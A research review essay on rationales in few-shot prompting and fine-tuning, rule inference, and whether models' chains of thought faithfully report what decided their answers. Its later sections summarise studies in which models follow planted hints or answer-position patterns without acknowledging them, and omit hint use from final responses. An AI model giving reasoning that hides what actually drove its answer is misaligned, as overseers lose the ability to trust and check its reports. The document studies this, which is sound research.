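Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, found that the same kind of explanation can have opposite effects in training and in prompts. The task was to predict from a person's health record whether they would be diagnosed with dementia within five years. GPT-5.4 was given the outcome and wrote the explanations ("rationales"). The researchers measured performance with ROC-AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random person who is later diagnosed than to a random person who is not, so 0.5 is no better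 than guessing.

Fine-tuning two Qwen models to output only the label gave an average score of 0.734. Training them to write an explanation first lowered this to 0.604 for a short paragraph and 0.592 for three fixed steps. A clinical expert rated a sample of the explanations highly, so poor explanations probably didn't cause the drop. In a separate run with Qwen2.5 7B, training on labels alone scored 0.782, compared with 0.738 when the explanations came before the label and 0.814 when the same explanations came after it.

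Su and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because the explanations' writer knew the outcome, while the trained model has to write an explanation before it knows the answer and then relies on it. Explanations in few-shot prompts often have the same weakness. A template about punctuation doesn't, because anyone can tell which sentence is true without seeing the label.

The explanations seemed to help as demonstrations. The average was 0.563 with a prompt that only asked for reasoning and 0.648 with five worked examples. However, the researchers didn't test five examples that gave outcomes without explanations, so the gain may come from the examples themselves.

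In the same study, the best model trained to explain first gave more weight to signs of general ill health, such as retinal disorders and duodenal ulcers, and raised 86 false alarms, compared with 26 for the best label-only model. The worked examples had a more useful effect on untrained Qwen3 8B. The share of its explanations that mentioned neurological problems or delirium rose from 13% to 80%, and its risk scores rose most for people with related conditions, such as stroke. The specific explanations may have directed the model towards these features, although no test set put them in conflict with others.

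Poor training results also occur outside medicine. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks and found that adding explanations before the answers lowered accuracy on 11 of them. It raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets.

### The missing comparison

A direct test could reuse the ambiguous demonstrations and test items of Si and colleagues. Suppose the intended feature is length. The explanations could take four forms:

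- **Template:** "The review is shorter than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 1."
- **Template with evidence:** "The review has two sentences, of 9 and 12 words, so it is shorter than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 1."
- **Evidence without the rule:** "The review has two sentences, of 9 and 12 words. Therefore, the answer is 1."
- **Swapped evidence:** the second form, with explanations exchanged among reviews that have the same label.

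Comparing h-accuracy between the first two forms would show how much specific evidence adds to a fixed sentence, and comparing the second and third would show how much h-accuracy depends on repeating the rule. The swapped version would show whether the evidence must be true of its own example or only look like evidence. The person or model writing the explanations would need to know the intended feature in advance.

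Whether explanations written for each example steer better than a fixed sentence would probably depend on the feature. For final punctuation, they would have little to add, because the only evidence is the mark itself and the template already names it. They are more likely to help with length and word overlap, which take some counting or matching.

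## Can a model's own reasoning find the intended feature?

A template names the intended feature in every demonstration, but a model that reasons freely has to find it. The model must discover rules that fit the demonstrations and, if several fit, choose the one the prompt's writer had in mind. Models from 2024 were often poor at discovering rules, and current ones are much better. But the ambiguous prompts of Si and colleagues mainly test whether a model can choose the intended rule, and there is less evidence about that ability, most of it indirect.

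### Naming a rule and finding one

According to the Bayesian theory that Tong and colleagues use, demonstrations that fit two rules equally well don't change a model's initial preference between them, and thinking longer about the same demonstrations can't change it either. Template sentences can, because someone who had sorted the reviews by sentiment would have little reason to write about exclamation marks sixteen times. Real models may not follow this theory, but they are unlikely to do better than the ideal reasoner it describes.

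In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), models that saw worked chains of thought quickly picked up the structure of the reasoning but still relied heavily on what they had learned in training. Enough examples shifted their decisions towards the prompt. Ambiguous examples probably wouldn't, since they favour neither rule, so the model may fall back on its training.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model found the right rule either. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of abstract puzzles, gives the example of a puzzle whose rule is to double each number in a list. A model that turns [5, 6] into [10, 12] may have inferred that rule, a rule for two-element lists only, or a complicated polynomial that happens to fit. The benchmark therefore requires models to state their rule as well as the answer.

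### Where reasoning did worse than answering directly

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether reasoning helps a model find a rule. It tested 16 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, on 8,594 problems from nine datasets. Each problem has a few input-output pairs that follow one rule, and the model must produce the output for a new input. For example, [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] becomes [53, 73] because the rule is to keep whatever follows the first zero.

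The demonstrations were the same in every condition and contained no reasoning. The researchers told the model either to give only the answer (direct answer) or to reason first (chain of thought). They also tried two more elaborate prompts. ReAct has the model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations, and tree of thought has it imagine three experts who compare their steps and drop out when they notice a mistake. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the models.

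| Dataset | Task | Direct | Chain of thought | ReAct | Tree of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transform a grid of symbols | 10.0 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| MiniARC | The same with small grids | 17.1 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| 1D-ARC | The same with a single row | 41.3 | 34.9 | 28.5 | 27.9 |
| RAVEN | Supply a missing symbol | 17.3 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| List Function | Transform a list of numbers | 44.6 | 38.8 | 35.3 | 31.6 |
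| SCAN | Turn commands into actions | 62.8 | 60.0 | 57.4 | 51.3 |
| MiniSCAN | Translate invented words | 20.9 | 17.2 | 15.7 | 15.4 |
| COGS | Turn sentences into a formal notation | 19.7 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| SALT | Translate English into an artificial language | 37.7 | 34.2 | 31.1 | 27.3 |

Direct answers beat chain of thought by about 5 points on average, ReAct by about 8 and tree of thought by about 10. The relative advantage over chain of thought was about 42% on the grid and symbol tasks and 10% on the text tasks. It also grew as the researchers raised the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15 on the two datasets that allowed this.

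Chain of thought came out ahead in only 16 of the 142 combinations of model and dataset. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, gained 3.4 points from it on the number lists but lost 16.8 on COGS. By contrast, chain of thought had produced some of its largest gains on school arithmetic. These problems leave the rule unstated, whereas an arithmetic problem states what the model has to work out.

### Distance, bad rules and silent successes

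Zheng and colleagues tested several explanations. One is that the reasoning puts distance between the demonstrations and the answer, so that the model makes less use of the examples. To separate distance from content, they had six models write irrelevant text before answering. The models recited between one and eight of Shakespeare's sonnets, or counted down from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. (The exception was the countdown on COGS, where models often refused to write out the long lists.)

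They then moved the reasoning instead of replacing it. They removed any final answer from each model's chain of thought and placed the rest before the demonstrations, so the model could read the same reasoning but nothing came between the examples and its answer. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of direct answering.

So distance explains only part of the harm. On MiniARC and COGS, models did better after reciting poetry than after reasoning about the problem, even when the poetry was longer, so something in the reasoning itself must have misled them.

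The researchers tested inferring the rule and applying it separately. In one test, the model saw the demonstrations and had to state the rule. In the other, it received the correct rule and had to apply it to a new input. They ran both tests on the number lists and on MiniSCAN. For the number lists, they could run the model's stated rule as a program. For MiniSCAN, another model judged the stated rules and agreed with human judges 97% of the time. On both datasets, models were worse at inferring rules than at applying them. That is encouraging for templates, because they supply the rule and the model only has to apply it.

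But the stated rules can't account for all the right answers. On MiniSCAN, models both inferred and applied the rule correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet they answered 16.7% correctly with chain of thought. In another problem, Llama 3.1 405B had to keep the elements of a number list that came after the first zero. It wrote that the rule was to pick out numbers that follow a larger number. Its program for this rule gives [89, 21, 53, 40] for the test list, but the model answered [53, 40, 93], which is correct.

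Zheng and colleagues explain such cases by two parallel processes. Explicit reasoning produces the written rule, and implicit reasoning recognises the pattern without putting it into words, as when the model answers directly. Among the cases where chain of thought succeeded, those with a right direct answer and a wrong written rule outnumbered the reverse by 7.5 to 1 for the number lists and 3.6 to 1 for MiniSCAN. They argue that chain of thought does worse because the written rules are often bad and the extra text weakens the implicit process that would otherwise have made up for them.

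This is plausible, but the evidence for the implicit process is indirect. The researchers took a correct direct answer from a separate run as a sign that the process had worked. Such an answer shows that the model could answer without reasoning, but it doesn't show that the implicit process worked in the run where the model reasoned.

Direct answers are also a problematic baseline. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 29 open models wrote long answers a third of the time even when told to show no working. They compared these requested answers with forced ones, where they began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 points from chain of thought over its requested answers and 16.0 over its forced ones. Zheng and colleagues only requested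 direct answers. Any reasoning in those answers would have made their two conditions more alike, so it probably doesn't explain why reasoning did worse, but it makes the size of the gap less certain.

### Models trained to reason

Zheng and colleagues tested three models that OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek had trained to produce long chains of thought. These models can generate a rule, detect that it fails and generate another. The table compares their results with those of four ordinary models that answered directly.

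| Model | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.5 | 20.4 | 23.7 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.8 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.7 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 25.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5 | 30.8 | 21.1 | 26.5 |
| **Long reasoning** | | | | |
| QwQ 32B | 18.7 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| o1-mini | 30.2 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9 | 24.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |

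The reasoning models did no better on average while generating about 40 times as much text, as the researchers stress, but they also had the best score on two of the three datasets. DeepSeek-R1 beat every direct-answering score on RAVEN, where ordinary chain of thought had done worst relative to direct answering. By early 2025, training a model to reason seems to have removed much of the harm, at least for the best of the three reasoning models.

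### What changed by 2026

Results from 2026 show that some models can infer rules from examples. The best direct score on ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, was 17.3% in the 2025 study. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 95%, though the puzzles may not be the same.

Scores on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, show how quickly this happened. In June 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks, reported that reasoning systems from every major lab had failed on it completely. A year later, LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2* page listed GPT-5.5 at 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the annual competition scored 91.25% in December 2026, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

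Some of these systems do more than write a chain of thought. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. In it, several agents write candidate rules as programs and test them, and a further step inspects and revises their solutions. Such a test would have caught Llama's bad rule for the number lists. The first demonstration begins with 81 and 18, so the rule would have put 18 into an output that should have started with 41.

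Distance also seems to matter less when the earlier reasoning contains something useful. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to learn the unstated rules of games by playing them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Its notes recorded what it had already tried, which an unrelated text such as a sonnet would not. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported that the newer model scored 62.7% with a standard setup that carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep.

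Models have also improved on tasks that don't involve grids. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compared models with computer science students on cases from a detective board game. Over nine months of 2025, the expected performance of AI rose from the bottom quarter of the students to the top 14%. Reasoning models had an advantage in inductive reasoning when the evidence was incomplete and they had to make a bold guess from several small hints.

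Reasoning can still lower accuracy on easy patterns. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6 27B scored 95.2% with four demonstrations when it answered without thinking and 88.6% when it thought first. But DeepSeek-R1 32B, which always reasons, scored over 99% on two of the tasks. Comparing the strongest models with and without reasoning is becoming harder because, as Ariel and colleagues note, flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off.

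These successes don't show what a model would do with ambiguous reviews. Testing rules against the demonstrations removes those that don't fit, so if sentiment and punctuation both fit all sixteen reviews, the test won't rule out either one.

### Warning a model about misleading features

Even when a model reasons about an ordinary question, it may follow a cue that usually goes with the answer. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this with questions about pictures. For example, a model might answer that it is raining when a picture shows a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine.

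The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, which left 194. For each, the researchers generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases where at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate with the feature present.

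They then compared three prompts. One asked for a direct answer and another for step-by-step reasoning. The third, which they call "spurious-aware", warned that the picture might contain misleading features and told the model to describe them first, then answer without relying on them. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Prompt | Original pictures (124) | Generated pictures (1,240) | Ordinary questions (1,240) |
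|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 16.1 | 42.9 | 80.5 |
| | Step by step | 25.0 | 48.4 | 77.7 |
| | Spurious-aware | 41.9 | 58.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Direct | 35.5 | 29.8 | 69.6 |
| | Step by step | 33.1 | 38.2 | 70.5 |
| | Spurious-aware | 50.0 | 52.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Direct | 37.9 | 41.8 | 70.2 |
| | Step by step | 37.9 | 48.8 | 74.7 |
| | Spurious-aware | 51.6 | 56.9 | 72.2 |

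Yang and colleagues call the improvement from step-by-step reasoning insignificant. On the original pictures, only GPT-4o improved. That result is hard to interpret because the researchers had chosen those questions because GPT-4o answered them wrongly, so any change of prompt would probably have corrected a few. The gains of 5 to 8 points on the generated pictures look more real, but are much smaller than the 15 to 23 points from the warning.

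The warning is halfway between free reasoning and a template. It describes the kind of thing to look for but leaves the model to identify the umbrella. With the warning, all three models scored above chance on the generated pictures, and their scores on ordinary questions barely fell. They still scored about 15 to 20 points lower on the generated pictures than on ordinary questions. A prompt that named the umbrella might have narrowed this gap further, but the researchers didn't try one.

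These questions are also easier than the ambiguous reviews in one respect, because they state the task. If the task is judging the weather, a model can infer that the umbrella is irrelevant. The reviews are labeled 1 and 0, which doesn't indicate which of two features is misleading.

### Does a model choose the simplest rule?

One way to choose between rules that fit is to prefer the simplest. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models do this. They built small fictional worlds in which invented kinds of creature form a family tree, then removed some of the facts. The model had to propose hypotheses to explain a set of observations. Its answer counted as weakly accurate if the hypotheses explained every observation, and as strongly accurate only if they matched the simplest set.

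They also scored how economical each set of hypotheses was. Let n(h) be the number of times that hypothesis h appears in the proofs of the observations. The quality of a set H, compared with the simplest set H*, is

q(H) = (average of n(h) over H) / (average of n(h) over H*),

or zero if H fails to explain the observations. In their example with real animals, the simplest set has three hypotheses, one of which is that all rodents are mammals. Each appears three times, for an average of 3. A clumsier set replaces the one about rodents with separate hypotheses about rats and squirrels and adds an unnecessary one about cats. Its five hypotheses appear 10 times in total, for an average of 2, so its quality is 2/3, or 0.67.

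All seven models scored above 80% when the tree had one level and a single fact was missing. With several missing facts, most fell from above 80% to below 50% when the tree grew from one level to two. GPT-5.4 and o3, the strongest reasoning models in the study, did better than Llama 3 70B throughout. On shallow trees they could explain nearly everything, but they found the simplest explanation noticeably less often, and this gap remained as the trees grew. Models sometimes repeated the observations as hypotheses, or got a relation backwards, proposing for example that all mammals are cats.

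Eight worked demonstrations improved strong accuracy on the deeper trees when the demonstrations used equally deep trees, but demonstrations with one-level trees made no significant difference. So examples can teach a model how to look for economical explanations, but apparently not if they are much easier than the problem it has to solve.

Even a model that always preferred the simplest rule wouldn't reliably find the intended feature. Measured by the steps a program would need, a rule about the last character of a review is simpler than one about the reviewer's mood, yet most people would guess mood. GPT-3 also used sentiment. Which rule looks simpler depends on the concepts a reader or model already has, and the writer of the prompt may want the more complicated one.

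### When a rule should apply

A model can also correctly infer the rule behind the examples but apply it to a question where it doesn't hold. *When Context Misleads*, the study that traced misleading answers to late layers, includes a 3,500-question benchmark for this problem. Each prompt presents a false theory with solved examples, then asks a question about the real world.

In one case, the prompt's writer invented a law of mechanics in which force equals mass times final velocity, divided by time. Three examples follow this law. The question is about the actual average force on a 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The invented law gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons. Real physics uses the change in velocity, which gives 4 × 6 / 3 = 8 newtons.

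The main measure is the share of real answers among all answers that match either rule. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of six recent models with 55.1%. Four others scored between 37% and 45%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.6%. The researchers conclude that strong models infer the rule from the examples but often fail to judge whether it applies.

The expected answer isn't always clear. In the mechanics example, according to the prompt, the writer's force *is* the actual average net force, so a model that answers 24 may have interpreted the request differently rather than gotten the physics wrong. The automatic scoring was also slightly biased against the real rule. In 100 difficult responses that contained both answers, it matched human judgments on all 43 that settled on the false rule but only 47 of the 54 that settled on the real one.

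The examples misled Qwen3 base models more than the written theory did. Removing the examples raised the share of real answers by about 30 points on average, and removing the theory raised it by 7.5. The models behaved more like davinci than text-davinci-002, which was little affected by examples that contradicted its preference. Training can improve a model's judgement of whether the rule applies. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples whose rule only sometimes applied to the final question, with ordinary sentences indicating when it did. The share of real answers rose from 20.5% to 43.3% for Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed for Qwen3 4B.

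A template has the same weakness if its writer chose the wrong rule, because it supplies the rule without any reason to doubt it. A model that reasons freely can at least consider whether the rule is wrong, although the benchmark results suggest that current models often don't.

### One prompt, answered twice

The following contrast is illustrative, and the answers are invented. The prompt's writer wants to sort reviews by topic, with 1 for films and 0 for restaurants. With template explanations, the prompt is:

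```
Input: I stayed in my seat until the last of the credits had rolled. The review is about a film. Therefore, the answer is 1.
Input: The soup arrived cold and the waiter never came back. The review is about a restaurant. Therefore, the answer is 0.
Input: We have already booked a table for next week.
```

The model continues the pattern:

> The review is about a restaurant. Therefore, the answer is 0.

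Now suppose that the demonstrations have only their labels and the prompt asks the model to work out the rule first. It might write:

> The first reviewer stayed for all the credits, which suggests they enjoyed the film. The second complains about the food and the service. So 1 seems to mean a favourable review and 0 an unfavourable one. The third reviewer is going back next week, so they must have liked the place. The answer is 1.

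Every step is reasonable, and the rule fits both demonstrations, so checking the work would reveal no error. More thorough reasoning might show that 1 could also mean "film", but the model would still have to guess which rule the writer meant or request clarification.

Adding one scathing film review with the label 1 to the prompt could change the second answer, because a model that checked its rule against the demonstrations would have to reject sentiment and use another feature. Eight such reviews had little effect on text-davinci-002 when sentiment competed with punctuation. A current reasoning model might need only one, and rerunning the settling-examples condition with and without reasoning would test this.

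## Does the stated reason show which feature decided the answer?

A stated reason can change a model's answer without reporting what decided it. For example, a review might end in a full stop, but its favourable sentiment might lead the model to write that it ends in an exclamation mark. If the model then gives the digit that goes with an exclamation mark, the stated reason has affected the answer, but the sentiment has decided it.

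Even when the explanation is true, the output doesn't show which feature decided the answer. If a favourable review ends with an exclamation mark, the model may describe the punctuation correctly and give the matching digit even though sentiment determined the digit. The explanation would still be factual and consistent in Ye and Durrett's sense.

### A pattern that models followed but didn't mention

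The closest parallel to the template experiment is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. They used multiple-choice demonstrations with sound reasoning but reordered the options so that the right one was always (A). The demonstrations fit two rules, "work out the answer" and "choose (A)", just as the ambiguous reviews fit both sentiment and punctuation.

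*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose (A), the option that the pattern favoured. They wrote detailed reasoning in support of it even when it was wrong, and never mentioned the order of the options. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, but the effect of position alone may have been smaller, because Turpin and colleagues also tried other cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert.

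The demonstrated reasoning in that experiment showed how to do the task in far more detail than a template does, yet a rule that appeared in none of the reasoning still influenced the answers. So a model may still be using sentiment even when the template mentions only punctuation.

Templates also make the problem harder to detect. A model that writes a free chain of thought can mention the position of the options, so it is at least informative if it doesn't. But a template about punctuation leaves no place to mention sentiment. If the model relies on sentiment anyway, its explanation omits the real cause and names a feature that played no part.

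### How often models mention a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, a judge model (Claude Sonnet 4) assessed whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint and depended on it. On average, the reasoning did both in 69.7% of these cases, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate also varied with the hint.

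| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 |

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports 59%. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', the model may have changed, and the judges used different criteria. For the professor hint, a second method that counted any matching phrase gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The comparison within the 2025 paper is more informative because both models took the same test,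 and R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time while the ordinary DeepSeek model did so only 7% of the time.

Young also included a position cue, which moved the suggested answer to (A). The cue changed the answer to (A) in only 186 of nearly 6,000 runs, but each prompt contained a single question and no demonstrations, so there was no pattern to follow. The result therefore isn't evidence that newer models resist the pattern that Turpin and colleagues used.

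Unlike most hints, the features in the review experiment are also unstated. A review ends with an exclamation mark, for example, with no explanation that this matters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and unstated cues in 15 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling refugees, the prompt either summarized the user's political leaning or included raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

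The researchers measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer when the answer followed the user's preference. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when they had to infer the preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the cue and V is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, then F(1 − V) is the share of all answers that follow the cue without recording the decision. With invented values of F = 0.5 and V = 0.4, that would be 30%. A model that favours sentiment resembles one that has inferred a preference, so reasoning that doesn't mention sentiment would be weak evidence that sentiment played no part.

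A model's final response can omit influences that appear in its reasoning. A keyword search of Young's data found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final responses. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that a prompt asking for exactly one option gives them little reason to discuss the hint in the response. A template sentence in a reasoning model's final response could likewise omit what the hidden reasoning relied on.

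A model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that its stated reasoning is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a short text can't include everything a network computes. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests. With a larger budget for generating responses, models mentioned hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it.

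The problem can also arise without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model could answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. The arguments for the two answers can't both be correct, even if each looks reasonable on its own.

### Is an explanation more faithful when it comes first?

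*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* compared explanations written before the answer with explanations written after it, and found that writing the explanation first did not make it more faithful. This gives no reason to think that the explanation-first order Si and colleagues used protects against a false account. The paper defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes the true factors behind the model's behaviour, and calls this explanatory faithfulness. Causal faithfulness, the answer's dependence on the written reasoning, is a separate property.

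The researchers tested explanatory faithfulness by inserting a random adjective or adverb into a question and running the model again. In one case, they gave Qwen2.5 72B a description of an older man sweeping the ground near a building and asked whether it entailed that he was outdoors. The probability of "entailment" rose from 0.2% to 93.8% when they changed "the building" to "the greyish building". The model's new explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour.

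For each insertion, let I be 1 if the model's answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Let E be 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. One of the paper's measures is the correlation between them:

φ = corr(E, I)

An older test counted only how many of the words that changed an answer appeared in the explanation, so a model could score perfectly by copying the entire question into every explanation. The correlation prevents this because a high score requires the model to mention influential words more often than other words.

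On the study's three datasets, explaining before answering generally did not improve accuracy or faithfulness. The researchers suggest that the models didn't need to reason first to answer these common-sense and entailment questions. The result may not hold for long calculations, but judging a review's punctuation or sentiment is more like the tasks in the study.

Model size affected faithfulness more than order did. Larger models within a family gave more faithful explanations, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on the task. The effect of length was harder to assess. Asking for concise explanations appeared to improve faithfulness, but few insertions changed an answer (1.4% for Qwen2.5 72B on one dataset), so longer explanations scored lower on the correlation because they mentioned many words that had no effect on the answer. The researchers therefore designed another measure that accounts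 for explanations at several lengths.

A template has much the same weakness as copying the entire question. It mentions punctuation in every response, whether or not punctuation mattered, so the mention alone doesn't show what decided the answer. The insertion test wouldn't suit a template either, because the word "greyish" could never appear in a sentence about punctuation, however strongly it affected the answer.

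The paper suggests a more suitable test for future work, using ambiguous tasks that a model could solve in more than one way. Researchers would make changes that affect only some of those ways, then check whether the explanation reports the one the model used. The reviews used by Si and colleagues are already ambiguous in this way.

### When the last sentence decides the answer

Another way to test an explanation is to damage it and see whether the answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how this test can mislead when the explanation ends by stating the answer. The models read a school maths problem with a completed chain of thought, then gave an answer. Garcia varied whether the reasoning and the final line ("The answer is" followed by a number) were each correct. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

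| Reasoning | Final line | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

Wrong reasoning did almost no harm if the final line was correct, while a wrong final line did great harm even after correct reasoning. The reasoning still had some effect, since the 8-billion-parameter model copied a wrong final line 64.7% of the time after correct reasoning and 92.0% of the time after wrong reasoning.

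A conventional test would not have shown this, because corrupting the last third of a chain lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, which makes the last steps look essential. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept the rest of the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

The wrong answer had to come at the end to have much effect. In one test, Qwen2.5 7B followed it 59% of the time when it was in the last line, but 2% of the time when it was in a header before the question. Larger models followed it less often. On the same problems, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) followed the wrong last line 30% of the time and Qwen2.5 32B followed it 1% of the time.

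The same problem would arise with a template, because "Therefore, the answer is 1" also states the answer just before the label. Suppose a researcher replaced a model's whole explanation with "The review ends with a period ('.'). Therefore, the answer is 0." If the label then changed to 0, the model might have used the statement about punctuation, or it might have copied the digit, following the pattern in all sixteen demonstrations.

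Garcia's results don't show how strongly this would affect the GPT-3 models, which belong to a different family and generation. But the researcher can easily avoid the risk by changing the statement about punctuation, supplying "Therefore, the answer is" and letting the model generate the digit.

### Evidence that models compute as they write

Written reasoning can still affect the answer. Garcia also stopped Qwen2.5 3B after each step of its own reasoning and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 1.5% before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the full chain. If the answers had been fixed before the reasoning began, the early scores should have been much higher.

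In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used small puzzles such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, where every value is a single digit. They trained linear probes to read the values of A and B from the model's internal signals at each point in the text.

Before Qwen2.5 7B began its chain of thought, the best probe for A was right 17.9% of the time. During the chain, accuracy rose above 97%. B takes only one addition, and the best probe for it before the chain was right 50.5% of the time, so the model had apparently computed it in advance to some extent. Eight other models gave similar results. When a puzzle included a variable that the answer didn't require, no probe could read its value reliably, which suggests that the model didn't compute every variable in the puzzle.

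Probes show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Kudo and colleagues therefore altered the model's internal signals after it had written its chain. Altering the signals for the chain could change the final answer, but altering the signals for the original problem did not. They conclude that the chain faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, used a related method on Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model. They gave it word problems with one demonstration, which either included reasoning or went straight to "The answer is". They then copied the outputs of attention heads from the run with reasoning into the run without it, just after that phrase. To measure the effect, they compared the model's score for the right token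 with its score for the best alternative. If M is the difference between the two scores, the share of the gap that copying closes is

R = (M_copied − M_direct) / (M_reasoning − M_direct).

R is 0 if copying makes no difference and 1 if it fully reproduces the effect of the reasoning. Copying from one head at a time had little effect, but copying from a selected group moved the model's predictions towards those of the run with reasoning. Random signals didn't have this effect, but signals from a different problem had a weaker form of it, so some of what the reasoning contributes isn't specific to the problem.

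There is also evidence that a model's stated reason can differ from how it reached the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, then described the digit-carrying method taught in school. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) refers to probing work in which models settled on answers early and kept writing reasoning. The text probably follows the computation more closely when the model needs the text to get the answer.

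A template is a weak case by that standard, because multi-step arithmetic requires intermediate results, whereas a model can judge a review's sentiment without writing anything. Kudo and colleagues also chose not to address whether the model's state before the explanation determines what the explanation contains, a question that matters a great deal for templates.

### Editing the review and editing the sentence

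Two kinds of edit would show whether the model used the feature that a template names. Both keep the demonstrations fixed and require the model to choose its most likely response each time, so that random variation isn't mistaken for an effect.

One test is to edit only the named feature in the input. If that feature is punctuation, the researcher changes "!" to "." at the end of the new review and has the model write its sentence and digit again. If the model uses punctuation, both should change. As a control, the researcher restores the punctuation and reverses the sentiment, for example by changing "superb" to "dreadful". In that case, neither should change.

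The other is to edit only the sentence. The review still ends with an exclamation mark, but the researcher begins the model's response with "The review ends with a period ('.'). Therefore, the answer is" and lets the model supply the digit. Barez and colleagues similarly propose that any step in a chain of thought is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The next table shows what should happen to the digit under different assumptions about how the model works.

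| How the model chooses the digit | Edit punctuation | Edit sentiment | Edit the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation determines the sentence, which determines the digit | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Sentiment determines the sentence, which determines the digit | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Punctuation determines the digit directly | Changes | Same | Same |
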